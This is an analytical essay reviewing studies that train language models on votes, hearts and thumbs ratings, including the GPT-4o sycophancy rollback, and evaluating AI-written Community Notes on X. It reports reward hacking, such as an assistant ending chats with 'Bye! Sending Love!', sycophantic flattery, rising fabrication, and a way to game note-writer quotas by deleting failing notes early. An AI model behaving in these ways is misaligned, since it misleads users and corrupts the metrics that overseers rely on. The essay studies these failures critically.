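Developers also use votes as preference labels, which record which of two texts people liked better. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained reward models first on millions of pairs of texts from Stack Exchange (the family of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow), Reddit and Wikipedia, then on much smaller sets of examples for particular tasks. The first stage helped, but it helped more when the models learned only to label each text good or bad than when they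 learned to rank the pairs. The difference in accuracy was about 5 percentage points when the second stage used 500 pairs and 2 points when it used 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspected that the models had to unlearn the forums' rankings before they could learn new ones.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a widely used Reddit collection, contains 385,000 preferences from 18 boards. As *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains, SHP counts a comment as preferred if it scored higher than an older comment on the same post. If a comment from noon has 60 points and one from 9 a.m. has 40, the noon comment wins. If the scores are reversed, the pair is weak evidence of preference, because the older comment had three more hours to collect votes. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives this as the reason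 for using timestamps. The rule deals with one exposure effect, but a newer comment can still win because of a lucky early upvote.

Researchers still use SHP, but it did badly in a recent comparison. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on several sets of human preferences. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. A separate language model compared the models' answers with reference answers. Results improved steadily with more data from HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines. Training on SHP left all three models worse than they were before fine-tuning.

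Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Reddit scores reflect visibility, humor and community norms as well as helpfulness. They also point out that SHP contains forum comments, while the judge compared an assistant's answers. Restricting the topics and filtering by score didn't help, which they take as a sign that the votes are the problem. But those steps don't change the style of the comments, so style could explain much of the result. To separate the effects of votes and style, researchers would need to have annotators relabel the same Reddit comments, then train one model on the votes and another on the new labels.

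### KARMA and truthfulness

*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) trained models on Reddit votes using a reward model and reinforcement learning. It collected about 400,000 comments from 14,000 boards and labeled a comment "rewarding" if its score was at least 40% of its parent comment's score. It then trained a small Llama model to predict this label from the text of the conversation, and the model was right about 71% of the time on comments it hadn't seen.

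They used these predictions as the reward for six models from the Falcon, Llama and Pythia families, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model. One answered ordinary chat prompts, so the reward was its only exposure to Reddit users' preferences during this training. The other responded to Reddit conversations.

Humor scores rose slightly for all six models in both versions, from between 0.489 and 0.512 to between 0.500 and 0.535. Half of the texts in the test are jokes, so if these scores are accuracies, even the best model did only slightly better than random guessing. The test also measures only how well models recognize jokes, so it doesn't show whether they became funnier.

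The effect on truthfulness looks much larger. Scott and Roberts measured it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Model | Before training | Trained on chat prompts | Trained on Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama-8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
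| Pythia-70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

All six models became less factual when they trained on chat prompts, but the three Pythia models improved when they trained on Reddit conversations. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that factuality fell "across all conditions".

It's doubtful that those Pythia models really became more truthful. The 70-million-parameter and one-billion-parameter models ended with almost the same score (−5.435 and −5.436), and their bias and sycophancy scores were identical to three decimal places. (Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy.) Two models of such different sizes shouldn't match this closely. The training may have damaged both so badly that they behaved the same way, or the table may contain a mistake.

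Scott and Roberts conclude that the conflict between votes and truth is "embedded in the reward signal itself". But reinforcement learning against any rough reward might lower TruthfulQA scores. To rule that out, they would need to repeat the training with a reward unrelated to Reddit votes, such as one trained on shuffled labels or on annotators' ratings, and they report no such test. They did train two models with a second reward model, but it also predicted Reddit votes, and they give no TruthfulQA results from that training.

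They did check whether the models had simply forgotten facts, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores fell by at most 0.01 in the versions trained on chat prompts. This is useful evidence for the Falcon and Llama models but little evidence for the Pythia models, which scored between 0.20 and 0.25 before training, no better than guessing among four options. The best-supported finding is therefore that three models became less truthful without losing much knowledge. The size of the drop in truthfulness is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain the units of its TruthfulQA scores.

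The second reward model was also given the board each comment came from and the time it was posted. It predicted votes better, but the Falcon model trained with it did worse than the untrained one on humor, toxicity and sycophancy. The Pythia model's results were mixed. Scott and Roberts think the reward model learned shortcuts, such as which boards and hours attract votes, that are useless for judging a chatbot's answer. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, but it's plausible that a reward model that predicts votes better can be worse for training.

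Some scores improved after training on votes. Five of the six models trained on chat prompts became less toxic. Sycophancy scores also fell for five of the six, although the change across all six wasn't statistically significant. Reddit voters may have little reason to reward a reply for flattering someone else.

### LLUMI and replies to people in distress

Bystanders' votes might be more useful on a board where readers care about a particular kind of reply. *LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) used votes from r/SuicideWatch, a closely moderated board where people in crisis seek support. The goal was a small model that volunteers could run privately to help them write replies.

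The researchers started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and trained it to imitate 42,503 comments chosen from the three highest-scoring replies to each post. They then used DPO on 4,390 pairs of replies. Some pairs contained a very high-scoring reply and one that scored at least 15 points lower. Others contained a popular human reply and one the model had written, to train the model to prefer the human reply.

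In the first of two surveys, paid participants rated replies from three sources on a 1-to-5 scale without knowing how the people in distress had reacted. LLUMI averaged 4.36 for empathy and 4.47 for safety, compared with 2.93 and 3.15 for the original Reddit replies. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, got similar ratings to LLUMI (4.27 and 4.52) but did better on practical advice.

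It's odd that a model trained to imitate and prefer Reddit replies beat them so easily. An unfavorable sample of Reddit replies could explain some of the difference, but most of it probably came from Mistral, which could already write polished prose. LLUMI's replies scored 0.98 for formality, compared with 0.53 for the Reddit replies, so they clearly hadn't taken on the board's style. Participants never rated replies from the original Mistral, so the survey shows that people liked LLUMI's replies but not that the votes improved them. LLUMI's replies were also longer than GPT-5-nano's (239 words on average, against 155), which may have helped its ratings, as length does on Arena.

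Kim and colleagues then turned the survey ratings into 675 new pairs and trained LLUMI again. They describe the result as a modest improvement. The clearest gain was in practical advice, where its gap with GPT-5-nano shrank from 0.35 points to 0.08. Its small lead in empathy didn't grow, and its safety rating fell slightly further behind. The second survey used different posts, so small changes like these could be due to chance.

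The raters judged whether a reply seemed safe, and no clinician checked whether it was. In a separate test on counseling questions, GPT-4.1 gave LLUMI a factual rating of 3.98, compared with 4.00 for three larger models. But it found more unsolicited medical advice in LLUMI's answers (0.10, compared with between 0.01 and 0.05 for the others). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes may reflect what feels good to bystanders rather than what helps the person who posted. (They also built a tool that revises human drafts, and people preferred its version 82% of the time. It learned from revisions by GPT-5-nano, however, so that result says nothing about votes.)

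### Love reactions on Meta AI

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant on Love reactions, the heart emojis that users can add to a message. They chose these reactions partly because people who gave more on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant a week or two later.

Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, including 100,000 with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests. The researchers hadn't trained any of those versions to get hearts, so the correlation is evidence that the reward model worked before anyone optimized against it.

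The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three, but the weight on predicted hearts varied. In each training step, the model wrote four answers and learned from the best one. Finally, Meta randomly assigned each user to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

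| | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from real users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness, scored by a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is the strongest evidence from any of these projects that training on reactions gets more reactions from real people. It means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The paper's 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37% for this increase, and from about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain of 9.7%. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but they randomized users, who may each send many prompts. The true intervals are therefore probably wider,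 and the 9.7% gain could be due to chance.

The reward model also predicted larger gains than users showed. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%. The differences are within the margin of error, but selecting on an imperfect proxy should make actual gains fall short of predicted ones.

The losses in helpfulness and safety showed up in offline tests, so we don't know whether users noticed either one. A reward model trained on annotators' preferences gave the version trained most strongly for hearts a helpfulness score 16% lower than the baseline's. Unsafe answers rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions trained for hearts.

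The assistant's tone became more cheerful, but its answers stayed about the same length. It asked about half as many follow-up questions and began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye without having the pleasant chat first, which is an example of causal Goodhart.

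The goodbyes can't explain much of the gain, though. They appeared in about 2 more messages per 100, so even if those messages were twice as likely as average to get a heart, total hearts would rise by only about 2%. The general change in tone probably accounts for most of the rest. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may want a warmer tone.

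Han and colleagues didn't report a test of factual accuracy, so we don't know whether answers became less accurate. They found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, even though users sometimes gave hearts to answers they thought were correct. Such a reward puts little pressure on the model to get facts right. Any such pressure would have to come from the helpfulness reward, and the versions trained to earn hearts scored lower on it.

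### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and more recent data. It also added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because it can favor agreeable answers.

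A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.2 points higher than a flattering one on the main reward, but the flattering one scores 0.5 points higher on predicted thumbs. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.06. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.01. Reinforcement learning can then push the model toward flattery whenever a similar choice comes up, even though the margin is tiny. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.)

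User approval also influenced the decision to launch. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The results were good, but measures of approval are unlikely to catch a model that has learned to win approval by flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it.

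The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded, partly from user feedback, that something was wrong, and on Monday it started restoring the old version. So feedback helped reveal the problem as well as cause it. People may enjoy one flattering answer but be put off by the twentieth, or they may recognize flattery more easily in screenshots of other people's chats. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, also attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

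This failure affected real users, but it doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, gave no measurements and said only that each change "may have played a part". In its first statement, it also said it already used these ratings to shape its models, so the new element was apparently the separate reward. A useful experiment would have been to train the same update with and without that reward and compare the two versions for sycophancy. If OpenAI did this, it hasn't published the result.

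### An audience of language models

The projects described so far all used votes or ratings from people, but *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a language model in place of human voters. The projects also differ in who judged the trained models and whether anyone checked facts.

| Project | Source of the training signal | Who or what judged the result | Check on truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues (SHP) | Reddit voters | A language model | None |
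| Scott and Roberts | Reddit voters | Automated tests | TruthfulQA |
| Kim and colleagues | Reddit voters, then paid raters | Paid raters and GPT-4.1 | A rating by GPT-4.1 |
| Han and colleagues | Meta AI users | Users for hearts, automated tests for the rest | None reported |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users, among other signals | Users, staff and automated tests | No figures given |
| El and Zou | Simulated readers, voters and shoppers | Simulated audiences, plus people for sales pitches | GPT-4o looked for unsupported numbers and deceptive sales claims |

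El and Zou trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For the posts, each model received a news article and instructions to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. It wrote two posts, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them 20 times, each time playing a different character. The model then learned to imitate the winner. In a second version, it also learned to predict the reasons the characters gave for their choices.

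With the second method, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, and the share containing what El and Zou call disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's posts won 52.4% of the time, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, which was still higher than Qwen's. The abstract reports the rise for Qwen, as a 188.6% increase, but leaves out the fall for Llama.

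El and Zou counted a post as "disinformation" only if GPT-4o found numbers or quantitative claims in it that weren't in the article. In one example, the article said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post said 80. The check would miss an invented quote, and it would flag a correct number that wasn't in the article. Human evaluators agreed with 18 of the 20 GPT-4o decisions they reviewed on social media posts, so GPT-4o applied the definition fairly well.

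Each test used 1,024 articles, so Qwen went from about 17 flagged posts to 49, and Llama from about 80 to 57. Chance is unlikely to explain Qwen's increase, but it could more plausibly explain Llama's decrease. The untrained models show roughly how much these counts vary. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies. The audience shouldn't affect what an untrained model writes, yet Qwen's starting rate was 2.70% instead of 1.66%, and Llama's was 5.86% instead of 7.78%.

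The repeat also gave mixed results for training. Across the eight combinations of audience, model and training method, disinformation on social media rose in three and fell in five. Populist language in campaign speeches rose in all eight, but El and Zou detected it by looking for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which a speech can use without making a false claim.

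The only test of the trained models on people used Llama's sales pitches. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the simulated shoppers, so the simulation predicted the size of the overall preference well, at least for this task. El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so the result is somewhat less certain than the paper suggests.

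The test didn't measure whether people found either pitch misleading. GPT-4o had flagged 2.28% of Llama's pitches as misrepresentation before training and 2.60% after, or about 23 and 27 out of 1,024. That difference could easily be chance. The only result confirmed with people is therefore about persuasion, and it comes from a model whose measured rate of misrepresentation had barely changed.

El and Zou suggest that real users might discourage fabrication because they can use outside knowledge to penalize false claims. The simulated readers saw only the two posts and had no article to compare them with, but most people read social media the same way. Real voters might well reject an absurd claim that GPT-4o-mini accepts, but few would know enough about a bombing to object to a post that reports 80 deaths instead of 78.

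## Community Notes on X, where AI writes notes and people rate them

Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking program, requires a link with each note, so raters usually have a source to check, unlike the simulated readers in El and Zou's experiment. The program scores notes by bridging, which rewards approval from raters who usually disagree with each other, rather than by total approval as a forum does. X has let AI systems write notes since September 2025, but only people can rate them. The program therefore comes closer than any forum to testing how people vote on factual claims written by machines.

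### From a flagged post to a displayed note

A volunteer can write a note at any time on a post they think is misleading, but AI writers have to wait until readers show they want one. Readers can do this by pressing a button to request a note or by asking X's chatbot under the post whether it is true. X gathers these posts into feeds that outside developers' programs can read. A program picks a post, researches it and submits a note, which X labels as AI-generated on the rating form.

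Volunteers then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can tick reasons such as "good sources" or "incorrect". An algorithm turns the ratings into a helpfulness score. If the score is high enough, the note gets helpful status and X shows it to everyone under the post. Some notes get not-helpful status, but most stay at "needs more ratings". *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note needs about ten ratings to reach helpful status and about five to reach not-helpful status. In June 2026, 54% of the notes at "needs more ratings" had fewer than ten ratings.

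### The bridging formula

The core of the algorithm predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give it as

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- $r_{un}$ is the predicted rating, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful.
- $\mu$ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
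- $i_u$ is how much more generous this rater is than others (or less, if it is negative).
- $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint and $f_n$ is the note's slant. Their product is positive if the two match and negative if they clash.
- $i_n$ is the note's intercept, the approval that the other terms can't explain. This is the helpfulness score.

A computer looks for the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings. It has no data on which party anyone supports, so it estimates viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the resulting positions line up closely with left and right.

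Suppose 30 raters have a viewpoint of +1, 10 have a viewpoint of −1, and $\mu$ and $i_u$ are zero. All of the 30 and none of the 10 call note A helpful, while 70% of the raters on each side call note B helpful.

| | 30 raters at +1 | 10 raters at −1 | All 40 raters | Intercept $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0.5 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 |

For note A, the formula has to predict 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so $i_n + f_n = 1$ and $i_n - f_n = 0$, which makes both terms 0.5. For note B, both predictions are 0.7, so $i_n$ is 0.7 and $f_n$ is zero. Note A would win a vote count, but note B has the higher intercept. In this setup the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates, so the 10 raters on one side count as much as the 30 on the other. Another thousand supporters at +1 wouldn't raise A's intercept.

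The real system has to estimate everyone's viewpoint from past ratings, and many raters are near the middle instead of at +1 or −1. Real scores are also lower, partly because $\mu$ and $i_u$ account for much of the approval. The notes Li and Bakker studied averaged about 0.25.

The example also leaves out a penalty that pulls each intercept toward zero, which matters most for notes with few ratings. Suppose it works as if five extra raters had each given the note a zero. Note B, with 28 helpful ratings out of 40, would score 28/45, or 0.62. If only 10 people had rated it and 7 had found it helpful, it would score 7/15, or 0.47, even though the same share of raters found it helpful. The penalty makes it less likely that a note scores high because of a few lucky ratings, but it also makes the score depend on how many people see and rate the note.

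The formula alone doesn't guarantee agreement between the two sides, either. A note that wins 100% of one side and 40% of the other gets an intercept of 0.7, the same as note B. X has further checks for such cases. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) describes a filter that holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, even if most of their ratings are positive.

There is some evidence that bridging works as intended. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the algorithm, used a survey to show that it was better than a version without bridging at picking notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful. But *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes a simulation in which small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared, and the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes.

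### An independent AI writer on live posts

Li and Bakker built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model (Grok-4-fast) searched for evidence, and another (GPT-5-mini) decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. GPT-5-mini wrote no note for 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to find the post misleading, and for another 7% because there was too little evidence. Li and Bakker compared the 1,614 notes the AI writer published on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

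Even with the label, the AI notes got better ratings than human notes from every political group. On average, 80% of the ratings left-leaning raters gave an AI note were "helpful", compared with 68% for a human note. The figures were 90% and 77% for raters in the middle, and 73% and 67% for right-leaning raters.

The AI notes' advantage looks smaller when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71% of these comparisons, the person gave both notes the same rating. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. This is probably the fairer comparison, though reading one note could have affected how the person rated the other.

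AI notes were rated better, but 13.1% of them reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human notes. The main reason seems to be that AI notes came later. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough readers had flagged it, while people could write as soon as they saw it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Later notes have less time to collect ratings. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the penalty then lowered their scores.

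| Notes compared | AI notes that reached helpful status | Human notes that reached helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within 60 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% |

The gap disappears among notes with at least 30 ratings, but choosing notes this way probably favors those that succeeded, because more people see and rate a note once X displays it. Comparing notes written at about the same time avoids this problem, but the 30-minute comparison has only 102 AI notes and 116 human ones, so it could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

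Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. On the scores X used, however, the AI note beat the human one only 46.4% of the time when every post counted equally. So there is good evidence that readers liked the AI notes at least as much as the human ones, but only weak evidence that they liked them much more.

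Purnell's result looks like the opposite. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 18.0% of all AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The results differ largely because the two studies counted different human notes. Li and Bakker counted only those on posts their AI writer had also covered, and 18% of them reached helpful status, about twice the rate for human notes in general. Posts that many readers have flagged also have many potential raters. People can also write notes on posts that almost nobody sees, and those notes lower the human average.

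The reasons raters ticked suggest what they liked about AI notes. In positive or mixed ratings, they credited AI notes more often than human notes with good sources (58% against 51%) and unbiased language (48% against 46%). In negative or mixed ratings, they complained of bias less often for AI notes (15% against 22%) but called them "incorrect" about as often (24% against 23%). AI notes probably drew fewer complaints of error overall, since they got fewer negative ratings, but raters didn't single them out as especially accurate.

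The most distinctive complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. Raters ticked this reason in 37% of these ratings for AI notes and 26% for human ones. Often the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it. Corrections like these can deserve a bad rating even when they are accurate, which is one reason an accurate note isn't always helpful.

### X's own writer and its use of ratings

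Most AI notes now come from the platform's operator. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe a system called the Community Writer. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Based on these shares, its notes were about 1.6 times as likely as everyone else's to reach helpful status, with about a quarter as many ratings per helpful note.

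X's Community Writer runs several accounts. DiResta (2026), who describes building her own AI note writer in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, says that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. The Community Writer has the same public interface and quotas as outside developers' programs, and people still decide which notes appear. But a blind spot in its model could affect a large share of the notes people see.

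Past ratings influence nearly everything the system does, starting with which posts it considers. A model predicts whether a post will get a note with helpful status, based on the post's content, its author's history and how many people are viewing and sharing it. On the largest feed, this model discards 83% of posts. Some of those are accurate, but others are false and have audiences too small to supply ten raters.

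Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts and write up to three drafts each. One is a standard model with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, was trained further on Community Notes data about what people found helpful. A smaller model, trained on raters' tags and notes' outcomes, picks the best draft from each version. This is a form of best-of-$n$ sampling, the method Gao and colleagues tested, with predicted approval as the proxy.

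The drafts must still pass several filters. One is another Grok model trained to predict whether a note will reach helpful status. A second compares each draft with the system's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures, and rejects it if it repeats a specific mistake. A third uses screenshots of the post and the cited pages to check, for example, that a supposedly recycled photo appears in the older source. This filter deals most directly with evidence, and it doesn't depend on ratings the way the first two do. On the largest feed, the system submitted notes for only about 12% of the posts it had drafted notes for, and about 11% of those posts got a note with helpful status.

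After a note is submitted, the system checks every 60 seconds how raters on the left, in the middle and on the right have responded, and it deletes notes that seem likely to fail. It usually waits for five ratings but can act on three if the prediction is certain enough. Deleting notes early saves raters' time, but it also brings back a problem from forums, because a few unlucky early ratings can remove a note before anyone else can disagree.

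Finally, ratings determine how many notes an AI writer may submit per day. The quota depends mainly on its hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{helpful} - \text{not helpful}}{\text{all notes counted}}$$

A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit up to 50 notes a day. The limit rises to 200 at 15% and to a maximum of 500 at 20% or more, though other rules limit new writers and sudden growth. A writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can submit ten times as many notes, and its daily successes minus failures can rise from 5 to 100. If at least eight of the last ten verdicts on its notes were "not helpful", its limit drops to two notes a day.

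Writers can greatly increase their quota by deleting notes before they are rated not helpful. Suppose 20 of a writer's 100 notes reach helpful status and 10 reach not-helpful status, for a hit rate of (20 − 10)/100, or 10%. If the writer deletes those 10 before their verdicts, they still count in the total but no longer count as failures. The hit rate becomes 20%, and the quota rises from 50 to 500 without any improvement in the notes. If the writers in Purnell's data deleted failing notes early, this could also have inflated his preferred measure of quality, the share of verdicts that are positive (88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones).

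The operator's Community Writer now has an advantage in speed. Li and Bakker's notes usually came late, but the Community Writer's success gives it access to the largest feed, where posts appear at a median age of about three hours instead of ten. When it and another writer both covered a post in June, its note came first 60% of the time. Some of its success is therefore probably due to exposure. Its notes also fill gaps, since 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human note, and 30% had no AI note.

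### Notes that people help revise

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a first draft and volunteers rate it and suggest changes in their own words. Grok then decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, through early May.

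About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Nearly half contained nothing that another person could verify. Grok was most likely to adopt criticism of a source (38% of the time) and edits to the writing (31%), and it almost never adopted value judgments (1%). About 5% of the suggestions objected to AI writing notes at all, and Grok rarely acted on those either.

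Helpfulness scores rose on average from the first version to the last, and notes with more revisions improved more. De and colleagues credit human feedback for this, but some of the rise could be due to chance. The system replaces poorly rated notes more readily, and a note with only a few ratings may have scored low through bad luck. Its replacement would then tend to score higher even if the text were no better. Low-scoring versions improved the most, which fits either explanation. X could distinguish the two by asking new raters to compare the old and new versions without telling them which was which.

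Even with these improvements, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. If De and colleagues counted each version separately, the rate per post could be higher, up to about 3.3%.

The shortage of ratings probably explains much of the gap. Collaborative notes had a median of 5 raters across all their versions, compared with 12 for AI-only notes and 23 for human-only notes. Each version starts collecting ratings from zero, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back for the second. Most collaborative notes therefore never got the roughly ten ratings they needed. Collaborative notes also covered different posts. Of these posts, 76.5% had no other kind of note, and they may have been harder to write about or less widely seen.

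Free-text feedback gives a model more information than a vote does, because a rater can say, for example, which date is wrong. But it takes more effort, and the people who provide it aren't typical. De and colleagues found that raters of collaborative notes were more politically polarized than other raters and had rated far more notes. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints led to smaller improvements.

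### Does cross-partisan approval track accuracy?

The formula has no term for truth. Raters can mark a note as incorrect, but they are mainly asked whether it is helpful. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) presents this as a strength, because a correction does little good if the people who believed the false post reject it. That is a good reason to use bridging to find persuasive corrections, but persuasive corrections aren't necessarily accurate.

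The most favorable audit covers human-written notes on COVID-19 vaccines. A team including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist checked a random sample of 205 notes from the year after December 2022, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. According to Miller and colleagues, the audit found 97% of the notes entirely accurate. Given the sample size, the true figure for such notes is probably between 94% and 99%.

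*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a less favorable picture of notes on health. It used a language model to evaluate notes that raters had found helpful, and 11.7% failed on relevance and 14.0% on correctness. Among 89 relevant but incorrect notes examined more closely, common problems were claims the cited source didn't support, distorted details and overreaching conclusions. People appear to have written most or all of the notes.

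The two results may be compatible. A note can be true even if its link doesn't support it, so the second test was probably stricter. Language models also make mistakes as judges, and good sources on vaccines are easy to find. Together, the studies suggest that most of these notes were accurate, with an error rate between a few percent and the low teens.

But a high accuracy rate among successful notes doesn't prove that the ratings selected for accuracy. If 97% of all submitted notes were accurate, notes picked at random would be just as accurate. A proper test would compare the accuracy of the notes that raters accepted with the accuracy of the ones they didn't.

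*Fact-check?* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It covers 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok to verify, and uses Grok's verdicts as the measure of truth. Writers flagged 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true. Among flagged posts, X displayed a note on 27.5% of the false ones and 15.5% of the true ones. A false post was therefore about 4.5 times as likely as a true one to get a displayed note.

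Writers contributed more to that difference than raters did. A false post was 2.5 times as likely as a true one to be flagged and, once flagged, only 1.8 times as likely to get a displayed note. The raters also had the harder job, since the writers had already left most of the obviously true posts alone. Displayed notes on true posts weren't all mistakes, since about 37% of them addressed framing, missing context or minor details without disputing the main claim.

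These figures suggest a real but modest link between approval and accuracy. But they depend on Grok being right, and Grok models also write many notes. If Grok wrongly classifies a post as false, it may both write a mistaken note and later confirm it, which would make the notes look more accurate than they are.

There is little evidence about AI notes in particular. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (CJR, 2025) examined notes from the first eight official AI writers and found numerous errors. One bot wrote that an event in September 2025 took place "after Trump's presidency ended", apparently without accounting for his second term. Raters kept that note and a similar one from appearing. Another bot claimed that a video of a recent protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved that note either, but people spread screenshots of the draft, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post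 he later deleted. These cases show that raters can catch errors by AI writers, but not how often they miss them.

### Shared mistakes and contested truths

Bridging can improve on a simple vote count if political taste is unrelated to accuracy. Suppose raw approval correlates with accuracy at +0.3, and half of the variance in approval comes from political taste. Removing that half would raise the correlation to about +0.42, the same increase as removing an equal amount of random noise.

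Community Notes' scoring can't remove a mistake that both sides make. Suppose a post correctly says that people use far more than 10% of their brains, and a note disputes it by repeating the old myth. If 80% of raters on each side believe the myth and rate the note helpful, the simplified formula gives it an intercept of 0.8 and a slant of zero. An accurate note about election fraud that 95% of one side and 25% of the other rate helpful gets an intercept of only 0.6. The false note scores higher, and adding more raters wouldn't help unless fewer of the new ones believed the myth.

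The same applies to anything else that both sides like. A calm tone and a link to a well-known news site can raise a note's score among both left- and right-leaning raters, so bridging counts their effect as helpfulness. *Beyond the Crowd* found that some of these notes had helpful status even though the linked page didn't support the claim.

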